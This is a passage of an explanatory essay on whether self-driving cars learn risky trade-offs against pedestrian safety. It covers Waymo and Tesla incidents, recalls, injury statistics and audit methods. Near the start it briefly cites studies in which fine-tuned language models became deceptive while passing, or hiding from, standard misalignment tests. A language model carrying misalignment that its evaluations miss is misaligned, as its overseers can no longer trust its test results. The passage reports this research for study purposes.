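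*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also cites an objection that training on narrow data doesn't realistically represent full training, and that researchers should mix in harmless examples. Car companies train on broad mixtures, which is a good reason to expect fewer dramatic changes. But this is less reassuring given the DeepSeek result, where mixing hid the misalignment from the standard test without removing it. The language-model experiments show that a narrow change in training can affect seemingly unrelated behaviour in ways experts didn't expect, though they don't measure how often this happens in cars.

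### Averages are easier to predict

The best evidence that driving systems are predictable comes from the Waymo study. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million weights, to predict the movements of road users. The lowest error they could achieve fell along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as they used more computation:

error = a × C^(−b) + floor

C is the amount of computation, a and b are positive numbers fitted to the results, and the floor is the error that would remain however large C became. Each tenfold increase in C reduces the part of the error above the floor by the same proportion. If one such increase cut that part from 100 to 80, the next would cut it to 64.

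Failures in closed-loop simulation fell along a similar curve. Earlier studies, which compared networks with different designs, had often found that networks with better open-loop scores didn't drive better. Baniodeh and colleagues kept the design the same and changed only the scale. With a reliable curve of this kind, a developer could estimate a larger network's failure rate before training it. However, the researchers warn that they tested too small a range of computation to establish a law for driving performance.

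The curve also combines several kinds of failure. A simulated drive counted as failed if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver, or if it caused a collision. Two networks can therefore have the same failure rate but pose very different risks, as these invented results show.

| Failures in 10,000 drives | Too much progress | Too little progress | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
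| Network A | 45 | 45 | 10 | 100 |
| Network B | 49 | 49 | 2 | 100 |

Scale didn't determine how assertive the cars were, either. At each step, the network generated 128 possible paths, and the car chose one by favouring paths that were close to the others and adding a bonus for progress. The researchers adjusted the bonus separately for each network until all of them had a similar ratio of too much progress to too little. The curve therefore compares networks whose assertiveness the researchers had already set. A company that chose a larger bonus could get a more hurried car from the same network.

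Limiting where a car operates also makes its behaviour easier to predict, which is a good reason to start in a small area. A robotaxi that stays in part of one city passes the same crosswalks thousands of times. Because the cars share their software, unsafe behaviour at one crosswalk should show up repeatedly, and the company can correct it. But new situations can still arise at a familiar crosswalk, such as a removal van parked beside it. And whenever the company expands the area or updates the software, some of its earlier experience becomes less reliable for predicting what the cars will do.

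### One scene in 100,000

Designers could forecast a car's average failure rate perfectly and still know very little about how it will behave in a particular rare situation. Suppose that 1 scene in 100,000 contains a crosswalk hidden by a removal van, and that the car fails in 1 per cent of all other scenes. Its overall failure rate would be about 1 per cent whether it failed in all of the hidden-crosswalk scenes or in none of them.

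Overall failure rate if it always handles the van correctly ≈ 1.000%

Overall failure rate if it always fails at the van ≈ 1.001%

In a test of 10,000 scenes, chance would typically move the measured rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which is 100 times the difference between these two policies. The test would also have about a 90 per cent chance of not including the van. A larger network will probably handle more rare scenes correctly, as BiT did with pixelated photographs, but the developer still wouldn't know whether it would handle the scene with the van correctly.

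*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured how much an average misses about the behaviour of language models. Across 104 fine-tuned models, scores on the standard eight-question test correlated strongly (0.84) with the overall size of the change in behaviour, but left 40.5 per cent of the variation in the models' behaviour profiles unexplained. Training on one set of misaligned maths answers produced a score of zero on the eight questions, despite a clear shift in deceptive behaviour.

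A fleet that passes a million crosswalks a day would meet the hidden crosswalk about ten times a day. If its cars have learned to slow only for buses, they will drive past it at 30 km/h every time.

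## Have learned risk trade-offs appeared on public roads?

The removal van and the hidden crosswalk were invented examples, but driverless cars on public roads have similarly driven past people waiting at crosswalks and past school buses that were letting children on or off. This behaviour looks like a trade of pedestrian safety for progress, but the cars didn't necessarily learn it. An engineer may have chosen a setting that produces it, or a human operator may have told the car to go.

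Much of the evidence comes from two American agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but can't impose them.

### A rolling stop that engineers designed

In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars running a test version of Full Self-Driving because a feature let them roll through all-way stop junctions at up to 5.6 miles an hour. According to Tesla's recall filing, the feature worked only if, among other conditions, the software detected no relevant vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction and every road leading into it had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. Tesla disabled the feature with a software update.

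Tesla's engineers had programmed the rolling stop, set its top speed and specified when the car could use it, so the cause was known, critics could dispute each number, and Tesla could switch the feature off. A neural network has since replaced that code. If a Tesla rolled through a stop sign now, it might be copying the drivers in its training clips, but the manoeuvre would look the same to a bystander.

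### Waiting at a crosswalk in San Francisco

In December 2024, The Washington Post published a test in which its columnist Geoffrey Fowler would step onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, look at an approaching Waymo and wait to see whether it stopped. Fowler recorded more than a dozen failures to stop in a week, according to *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024). A passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* says this happened even when he was stuck on a small median halfway across. The road's speed limit is 35 miles an hour, and the Pixel Envy article notes that many human drivers in the video didn't seem to stop either.

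A count of failures doesn't give a failure rate. Suppose 15 Waymos failed to yield to a pedestrian. If another 5 stopped, the failure rate was 75 per cent, worse than the 60 per cent for human drivers in the Minnesota study. If another 60 stopped, the rate was 20 per cent, much better than the human drivers' rate.

Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* summarises Waymo's explanation that its cars look for "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion. The cars also account for the speed and proximity of other vehicles, and might not stop if the cars beside them don't yield. Fowler took one step and then stood still, so the car had little forward motion to detect. The software may have correctly predicted that he would stay where he was. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, whatever they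 predict.

Under the invented cost function for the woman at the kerb, with its threshold of 1 per cent, the car would keep going if a pedestrian stood still and the software estimated a 0.5 per cent chance of her stepping out. It would rarely hit anyone this way, but it would stop for people who walk out boldly and make those who hesitate wait. Children and older people with good reason to be careful might wait longest.

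The part about neighbouring cars may have a safety reason. If one car stops and the next lane keeps moving, a pedestrian may walk out past the stopped car and into the path of a moving one. But the self-driving car could also have learned this habit from human drivers.

Waymo uses trained models to predict what road users will do, so the car almost certainly learned from data how to estimate Fowler's intentions. Waymo's public explanation doesn't make clear whether an engineer set the probability at which the car stops or the car learned that in training as well. A human operator is unlikely to have caused the behaviour, because it happened often and each pass took so little time.

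### How Waymo made its cars more assertive

A year later, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) described robotaxis that had become noticeably less polite. Marc Schreiber was still in a crosswalk when a Waymo began to accelerate, just after he had cleared the front of the vehicle. He guessed that the company had made the programming more aggressive.

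Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco and that overly passive cars become disruptive. For example, Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, and the company had to suspend the service temporarily. Ludwick also explained that road rules can conflict. A car shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but it also shouldn't obstruct traffic, so Waymo's cars now cross the line to get around a stopped delivery truck.

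People at Waymo therefore chose the direction of the change, but not necessarily how soon a car sets off behind a pedestrian. If the commercial system has a bonus for progress like the one Baniodeh and colleagues adjusted, raising it to stop cars getting stuck behind trucks could also make the cars hurry at crosswalks, even if nobody intended that. Ludwick didn't tell Bindley how the engineers had made the change, and he wouldn't comment on particular incidents.

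Bindley's examples are anecdotes. Police stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn in San Bruno, but the story of another rolling through a junction without fully stopping came from a resident's friend, and Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely. The article establishes a deliberate change in driving style, but gives no measurements of how much distance or time the cars left pedestrians before and after it.

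### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8.30 am, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The fullest account is NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The child got out of the fifth, moved towards its front and ran into the road through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 miles an hour. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

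Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the speed at contact as under 6 miles an hour. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026) quotes the company as saying that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. If both figures are right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with the human driver, because impact energy rises with the square of the speed.

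But the comparison is mainly about how well the car braked after the child appeared. It doesn't settle whether the car should have been going 17 miles an hour past a queue of tall vehicles outside a school. The effect of a lower speed is easy to estimate roughly, because equally hard braking over the same distance always removes the same amount from the square of the speed:

Amount removed = 17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

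Highest speed from which the car could have stopped = √253 ≈ 16 miles an hour

At 15 miles an hour, the same braking would have stopped the car before it reached her. The speeds are approximate, and a slower car would have arrived at a slightly different moment, so the outcome is uncertain. Still, driving 2 miles an hour slower could have made as much difference as the car's quick reaction.

NTSB places the crash in a school zone with a 25-mile-an-hour limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-an-hour zone the car had just left. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, in the slower zone. That is possible, but NTSB doesn't give the car's speed there. The car had recently turned left from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. It could have gone from 15 to 17 miles an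 hour over 8 of the 12 metres between the end of the zone and the crash with a gentle acceleration of about 0.8 metres per second squared.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day and the young pedestrians present. It reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Investigators also plan to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones.

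That intention matters for the cause, which remains unknown. The car was 8 miles an hour below the limit. Training may have taught it to slow down near schools, but not by enough. Engineers may have set a maximum speed for streets like this one. Or the car may still have been speeding up to 25 when the child ran out, in which case neither training nor a setting had slowed it for the school. The speed the software was planning for the next few seconds would distinguish between these explanations, and Waymo should have it in its logs. An operator in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision, but nothing in NTSB's account suggests that anyone was guiding the car before it.

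### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, passed close to children leaving a bus, and turned left around the front of the bus. In Austin, the school district recorded 19 cases by November. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of them, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that video of six cases in Atlanta shows a Waymo crossing a double yellow line at least three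 times.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Engineers had designed the cars not to get in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

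An unchanged rule can produce different behaviour when the software's predictions change, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a car moves off whenever it estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle. For a bus with its stop arm out, the old software estimates a 30 per cent chance, so the car waits. The new software estimates 60 per cent, so the car goes. The new predictions could be better on average, and engineers who checked only the rule would find nothing wrong with it.

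This is the best-documented case of a driverless car getting a priority wrong in a way that could hurt pedestrians. Waymo says that, after the fix, the car no longer puts moving out of the way ahead of "appropriately remaining stationary" for the bus. It is less clear whether the car had learned the wrong priority. Engineers had designed the feature. Waymo trains its predictions, so training probably shaped the new ones, but the recall report refers only to changes in the "method", which could mean a retrained network, a new design, or a different way of using the same network's output.

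Waymo found and fixed this problem fairly quickly. It dates the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company corrected every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of no collisions, and it states that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

The explanation doesn't cover every case. Atlanta's six incidents began in May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, so the August release can't have caused the first of them. In its recall report, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour, fewer than the cases the two school districts had recorded. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports another violation in Austin after the company said it had fixed the problem.

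### A wrong answer from a remote worker

A later case in Austin had a very different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident from video. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms was picking up students. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles drove past on the bus's side of the road.

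The Waymo then sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another vehicle passed it on the right. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

The car had stopped while human drivers kept going, and it moved because somebody gave it a wrong answer, though a person who saw only the end of this might conclude that it had learned to ignore school buses. The software was still partly at fault. It had low confidence about signals that were flashing in clear daylight, perhaps because of something it had or hadn't learned. Waymo had also designed a system in which one wrong "No" could send the car past a bus with its arms out. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable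 cause.

### The fix that may not have worked

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced that it had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed the defect. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. This is hard to reconcile with two earlier claims. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this area. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies autonomous vehicles, told KQED in January that a fleet that receives such patches "shouldn't repeat the same error twice".

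The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If the cars passed 10 buses a month before the fix and 3 a month over the ten or so school months afterwards, there would be 20 incidents before it and about 30 after, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70 per cent.

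Waymo told Reuters in its defence that it had received no citations since March 2026, which slightly weakens this reading. If incidents had also stopped then, most of the recorded cases would fall in the four months or so after the fix, and the drop in the rate would be smaller. But police don't issue a citation for every incident, so the two counts may not match.

The repeated incidents may also have several causes. The January case involved a remote worker, and changing the priority rule couldn't have prevented it. Riggs told KQED that he had examined some of the Austin cases and found that Waymo's cars weren't entirely at fault in all of them. He also said people were reporting different situations as if they were the same. In its query, NHTSA will examine what caused the incidents that followed the fix and whether the fix was adequate.

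### Tesla's red lights and school zones

In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation that covers about 2.9 million Teslas (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). It began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Carrier Management (2025). In six of the reports, a Tesla ran a red light and collided with other vehicles in the junction. By December, there were about 80 reports, including 62 complaints from drivers, according to EVMagz.

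Several of the early reports came from a single junction in Joppa, Maryland. If the cause had been inattentive drivers, the failures would probably have been more scattered. Something about that junction, such as the position of its lights, seems to have triggered the same mistake in the software the cars share.

A mistake about a traffic light isn't necessarily a risk trade-off, however. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency told Tesla it would assess whether the system can "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" signals, signs and lane markings. A car might run a red light because it fails to detect that the light is red, or because it detects the red light and responds badly, perhaps having learned in training to treat waiting as worse than the risk of going. The entry in a crash report would be the same in either case.

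Each of these crashes also involved a person who was supposed to be supervising the car and didn't brake in time, which further complicates the question. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports on a death in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on. The headline gives the system as "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot", two products with different capabilities. We can't tell from this why the car failed to stop, or even which software was steering.

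Tesla's robotaxis should provide clearer evidence, because many have nobody at the wheel. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in active school zones, and that the agency puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The evidence so far is thin. *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (UA.News, 2026) describes three social media videos and, by NHTSA's count, four incidents, with no crashes or injuries. The agency hasn't decided whether to open a formal investigation.

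If the claims are true, imitation is an obvious possible explanation, since many human drivers speed in school zones too. But a car could also speed because it hadn't detected that the lower limit was in force, or because an engineer had allowed it to exceed limits slightly to keep up with traffic.

### Waymo's pedestrian injury record

Waymo reports a strong injury record despite these incidents. In December 2025, the company claimed 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, NPR reports. Peña's figure of "twelve times fewer", quoted by KSAT, is the same claim, since one twelfth is about 8 per cent. Waymo also claimed a 91 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries of any kind. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week.

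Waymo produced these figures itself. NPR notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI support the company's broader claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Those analyses are useful, but they are weaker evidence than an independent estimate of the pedestrian figure would be. Riggs, who is far from hostile to the company, told KQED that Waymo's recent record of being open with its data was not great.

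A percentage reduction is also less certain when it is based on few crashes. Suppose, using invented counts, that human drivers would have had 50 pedestrian injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 4, a reduction of 92 per cent. Small counts vary a lot by chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of 4 runs from about 1.1 to 10.2, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 80 to 98 per cent. With 40 crashes against 500, the interval narrows to between 89 and 94 per cent. Both calculations treat the human figure as exact, which it isn't. Even an 80 per cent reduction would be a very large improvement for pedestrians, provided the human drivers in the comparison were using similar streets.

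The record therefore gives good reason to doubt that Waymo's cars are more dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers. It doesn't show whether the cars would injure even fewer pedestrians if they drove slightly slower past stopped vehicles in situations like the one in Santa Monica.

Injury figures also leave out most of the behaviour described here. None of the school bus cases in Waymo's recall report involved a collision, so they added nothing to its injury rate. Nor do the figures count a pedestrian who waits on a median while robotaxis pass, or who jumps back from a robotaxi. The figures also average over many versions of the software. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles at 2 million a week, so most of the total comes from cars running other versions.

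### Why a wrong priority is hard to trace to training

A driving system can make the same dangerous move for several reasons. It may fail to detect something or wrongly predict what will happen next. The move is plainly a trade-off only if the system gets both right and makes the move despite the risk.

Two other Waymo recalls from 2026 show how hard it is to tell a bad trade-off from a failure of perception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, may slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to cross. The fault seems to lie in the car's response, since it detected the water, but it may also have underestimated the depth. A second recall, which Waymo decided on in June, concerns construction zones on freeways. In the report published by NHTSA (2026), Waymo attributes the behaviour to "inappropriately prioritizing"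 the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Waymo did not settle on one of these causes, even though it had the cars' logs. Neither recall is mainly about pedestrians, but an outsider trying to explain why a car drove past a pedestrian at a crosswalk has much less evidence than Waymo had.

The school bus case adds the difficulty that two causes can be necessary at once. Waymo's account implies this pattern for a car that has stopped for a bus:

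| | Predictions before August 2025 | Predictions after August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the feature for priority vehicles | Waits | Waits |
| With the feature for priority vehicles | Waits | Drives on |

Removing either the feature or the new predictions would have kept the car in place, so it makes little sense to ask how much training is to blame, even if training produced the new predictions. Waymo's checks before release didn't prevent the behaviour.

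NHTSA has asked Waymo for evidence that could separate such causes. In a December 2025 letter, it requested the paths the car planned in each incident, the movements the car predicted for other road users, and a brief explanation of the decisions that led to the violation. It also asked what part remote workers played and how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

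No published evidence from these cases shows that training alone taught a car on public roads to trade pedestrian safety for time. The school bus cases support the narrower but still serious conclusion that a routine update led cars to prioritize clearing the way over waiting for children, and that Waymo found out only after the cars had begun doing this in traffic. Waymo hasn't disclosed how its cars choose their speeds near pedestrians, so the public can't confirm or rule out a learned trade-off in the crosswalk test or the approach to the school in Santa Monica.

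## How can tests and crash records reveal the trade-off?

When the columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Waymo's cars at a San Francisco crosswalk, he couldn't repeat an approach exactly or find out how fast the same car would have driven with nobody waiting. An auditor with the driving software and a good simulator can do both, and can use the results to estimate the car's implied trade-off.

### A worked audit

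The auditor starts with a set of related scenes, such as variations on the earlier example in which a car drives past 100 metres of parked vehicles and a pedestrian might step out. The scenes differ in what blocks the view, how far ahead of the car the pedestrian appears, whether the pedestrian is an adult or a child, and time pressure, which the auditor can create by putting a queue of traffic behind the car. The auditor first changes one factor at a time. If the car passes at 30 km/h with an empty road behind it and at 40 km/h with a queue, the queue caused the difference. The auditor then tries combinations, because a car might drive faster only when it has a queue behind it and a van blocks its view.

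In each run, the auditor records the car's speed, how close it came to the pedestrian, whether it gave way and how long the pass took. Runs in which nobody steps out are just as important because they show how fast the car drives before it has anyone to react to.

The next step is to convert impact speeds into injuries. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted a curve to 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Severe crashes were over-represented in their data, so they reweighted the cases to match national figures. With the pedestrian's age and sex and the height of the vehicle's front at their sample averages, the formula is

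P(serious injury or death) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091 × (v − 42.8)))

Here v is the impact speed in km/h and 42.8 is the average speed in the sample. Forgetting to subtract the average would give a risk of 91 per cent at 30 km/h instead of 16 per cent.

The table applies this curve to the braking figures used earlier (a half-second delay, then hard braking).

| Pedestrian steps out | Impact at 30 km/h | Serious injury | Impact at 40 km/h | Serious injury |
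|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m ahead | 23 km/h | 9% | 39 km/h | 31% |
| 8 m ahead | 10 km/h | 3% | 33 km/h | 21% |
| 10 m ahead | stops | 0% | 26 km/h | 12% |
| 12 m ahead | stops | 0% | 16 km/h | 5% |
| Average | | 3.1% | | 17.2% |

Suppose somebody steps out at one of these distances once in every 10 million passes, with each distance equally likely. Driving at the faster speed saves 3 seconds per pass.

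Extra risk per pass = (0.172 − 0.031) / 10 million ≈ 1 in 71 million

Time saved per extra injury = 71 million × 3 seconds ≈ 7 years

How often people step out is an invented figure and the least reliable one here. If the true figure could be three times higher or lower, the implied trade-off could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 years. But this uncertainty cancels out when the auditor compares two speeds or two versions of the software in the same scenes. When someone steps out, the faster car is about 5.5 times as likely to injure them seriously, regardless of how often people step out. An auditor who repeats the same scenes for every release can therefore detect a change in risk more reliably than they can estimate the absolute risk.

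On the curve, each extra km/h multiplies the odds of a serious injury by about 1.10, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.07 to 1.13. The curve also gives a risk of about 1 per cent at zero speed, so the auditor has to enter zero by hand when the car stops in time.

Monfort and Mueller left out children because a child's height changes how a vehicle's front strikes the body. The audit can still compare how a car behaves around adults and children, but it needs other evidence to estimate a child's risk of injury from an impact.

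How badly a crash injures a pedestrian depends on the vehicle as well as the software. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), the American insurers' road safety institute's summary of a study by two of its researchers, compares a car and a pickup of median height. At 15 miles an hour, the risk of serious injury is 9 per cent for the car and 11 per cent for the pickup. At 35 miles an hour, it's 52 and 91 per cent. Installing the same driving policy in a taller vehicle would therefore increase the harm to pedestrians, even if every speed and gap stayed the same.

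### Why didn't the car slow down?

The audit measures how much risk the car takes, but not why. In the formula for the woman at the kerb, the car slowed if penalty times probability came to more than 2 points. Suppose the true probability is 2 per cent and the car holds its speed. An observer learns only that the product was below 2, which could have happened in three ways. The car may have failed to detect her. It may have detected her but predicted a probability of 0.5 per cent, which gives 0.005 × 200 = 1 point. Or it may have predicted 2 per cent correctly but applied a penalty of only 50, which also gives 1 point.

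In a modular system, the auditor can separate these causes by replacing one stage at a time with correct information from the simulator.

| The planner receives | If perception is at fault | If prediction is at fault | If the penalty is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its usual input | Holds speed | Holds speed | Holds speed |
| Exact positions of everyone nearby | Slows | Holds speed | Holds speed |
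| Exact positions and correct probabilities | Slows | Slows | Holds speed |

The simulated cars in Tartu received the pedestrians' exact positions, so the cars that cut across in front of people didn't do so because they failed to detect them. A missing penalty is a likely cause, although the policy may also have correctly predicted that the pedestrians would keep to their paths.

The test is harder to interpret on real cars. If a car has more than one fault, fixing perception alone can leave the behaviour unchanged, and the auditor may wrongly rule out perception as a cause. A planner trained on imperfect detections may also behave strangely when it receives perfect ones, because they differ from its training data.

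An end-to-end model may not give the auditor a list of objects to replace. The auditor can instead make the pedestrian easier to see, for example by moving the scene from dusk to midday. If the car then slows, it probably had trouble detecting her at dusk. If it still doesn't slow, the model may have made a wrong prediction or learned to give her a low priority.

### Working backwards to a reward

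*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a more general approach, in which a researcher observes behaviour and calculates what reward function would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the central difficulty, which is that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the function that best distinguishes the observed policy from worse ones. This is a sensible convention, but it isn't evidence that the chosen function is the true one.

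More observations can remove some of this ambiguity. If a car chooses 40 km/h over both 30 and 50, that limits its implied trade-off to a range, which its choices on other streets can narrow. This works if the car always picks the best action according to its reward, but if it makes mistakes, almost any explanation can fit its behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for an observer who doesn't know the agent's planner, which is their term for how the agent turns its reward into actions. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy is enough to prove this.

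A car that keeps well away from pedestrians may be competently pursuing a reward for avoiding them. It would drive in exactly the same way if it had a reward for hitting them and a planner that always chose the worst available action. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost no complexity. We reject the second explanation because of what we assume about the car, and no amount of watching it drive could prove those assumptions right. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers a reward needs such assumptions.

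Their proof concerns humans, whose planners nobody can inspect. Someone auditing a self-driving car can do better if the developer discloses how the software selects a path, but an approximate description may not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

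The car at the kerb gives a small illustration. Suppose it slows in 90 per cent of runs, and the auditor uses a common model in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(slow) / P(hold speed) = e^(b × advantage of slowing)

The constant b describes how consistently the car picks the better action. The advantage of slowing is 0.02 × penalty − 2 points, and the odds of slowing are 9 to 1. From this same behaviour, the auditor calculates a penalty of about 210 points if b is assumed to be 1, and about 320 points if b is assumed to be 0.5.

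Researchers have also begun to use the method on language models, where the same ambiguities apply. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats a trained model's answers as expert demonstrations and infers a hidden reward from them, to study the model's weaknesses and biases.

A regulator who wants to limit harm doesn't have to solve this problem, because the implied trade-off describes what the car does, whatever the cause. Engineers need to know the cause to correct the behaviour, since better detection would fix a car that drives too fast because it misses hazards, but wouldn't slow one that drives fast for another reason. Anyone predicting what the car will do on streets the audit didn't cover also needs to know the cause.

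### Choosing which tests to run

Tests on a track or road cost more than simulated runs, so the auditor has to choose them carefully. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) proposes a way to combine existing recordings with a small number of extra tests, called probes. The recordings come from a different driver, such as a human or an older version of the software, and may contain very few of the situations that the new software often gets into.

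Their method measures the mismatch by squaring the share of time the new software spends in each situation, dividing by that situation's share of the data, and adding up the results:

mismatch = Σ (share under the new software)² / (share in the data)

The mismatch score is 1 when the recordings perfectly match the new software's driving. Suppose the new software does half its driving beside parked vans, but vans appear in only 5 per cent of 1,000 recordings. The mismatch is then 0.5²/0.95 + 0.5²/0.05 ≈ 5.3. Running the new software normally for 50 probes would reduce it only to about 3.8, because half of those probes would cover open road, which the recordings already cover well. Running all 50 beside vans would reduce it to 2.9. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the mismatch sets an upper limit on the error in the final estimate.

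The method includes only situations that the car can reach by driving, which rules out having it suddenly appear beside the vans. It also divides the probes into three rounds and uses the results of each round to improve the next.

Li, Bi and Ding tested the method in a driving simulator with recorded traffic from Waymo's public dataset. They used recordings of human drivers and different kinds of probe to estimate the average safety penalty of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Random probes followed the human driver 80 per cent of the time and otherwise took random actions. The table shows each estimate's typical error over 50 repetitions, multiplied by 100.

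| Recordings | Probes | Recordings only | Random probes | Probes driven by the policy itself | Adaptive probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.82 | 3.57 | 3.11 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.86 | 2.51 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.77 | 3.00 | 2.07 | 1.13 |
| 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 2.88 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

With 1,000 recordings and 50 probes, the adaptive method's error was 70 per cent lower than with recordings alone and 52 per cent lower than with running the policy itself. More recordings barely helped, because they contained more of the same human driving. The adaptive method's advantage over running the policy almost disappeared with 200 probes. With 500 recordings and 100 probes, running the policy did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Two other statistical methods that used only the recordings were too unstable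 to include.

The study estimated a simple penalty for leaving the road or overlapping another object, which doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a parked car. It also discounted the penalty by 10 per cent for every tenth of a second, so a collision 2 seconds into a run counted 12 per cent as much as one at the start, and one after 4 seconds about 1.5 per cent. An audit of pedestrian risk would need to replace the penalty with injury probabilities and remove most of the discount. Li, Bi and Ding leave rare, very bad outcomes to future work. An outside auditor would need the developer's help, because the method requires the probability of every action the policy might take.

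### Searching for failures in a simulator

*Adversarial scenario search* looks directly for rare, very bad outcomes. A program changes details of a scene, such as when the pedestrian steps out and how fast she walks, and keeps the changes that make the outcome worse. It might find the removal van at the hidden crosswalk much sooner than random testing would.

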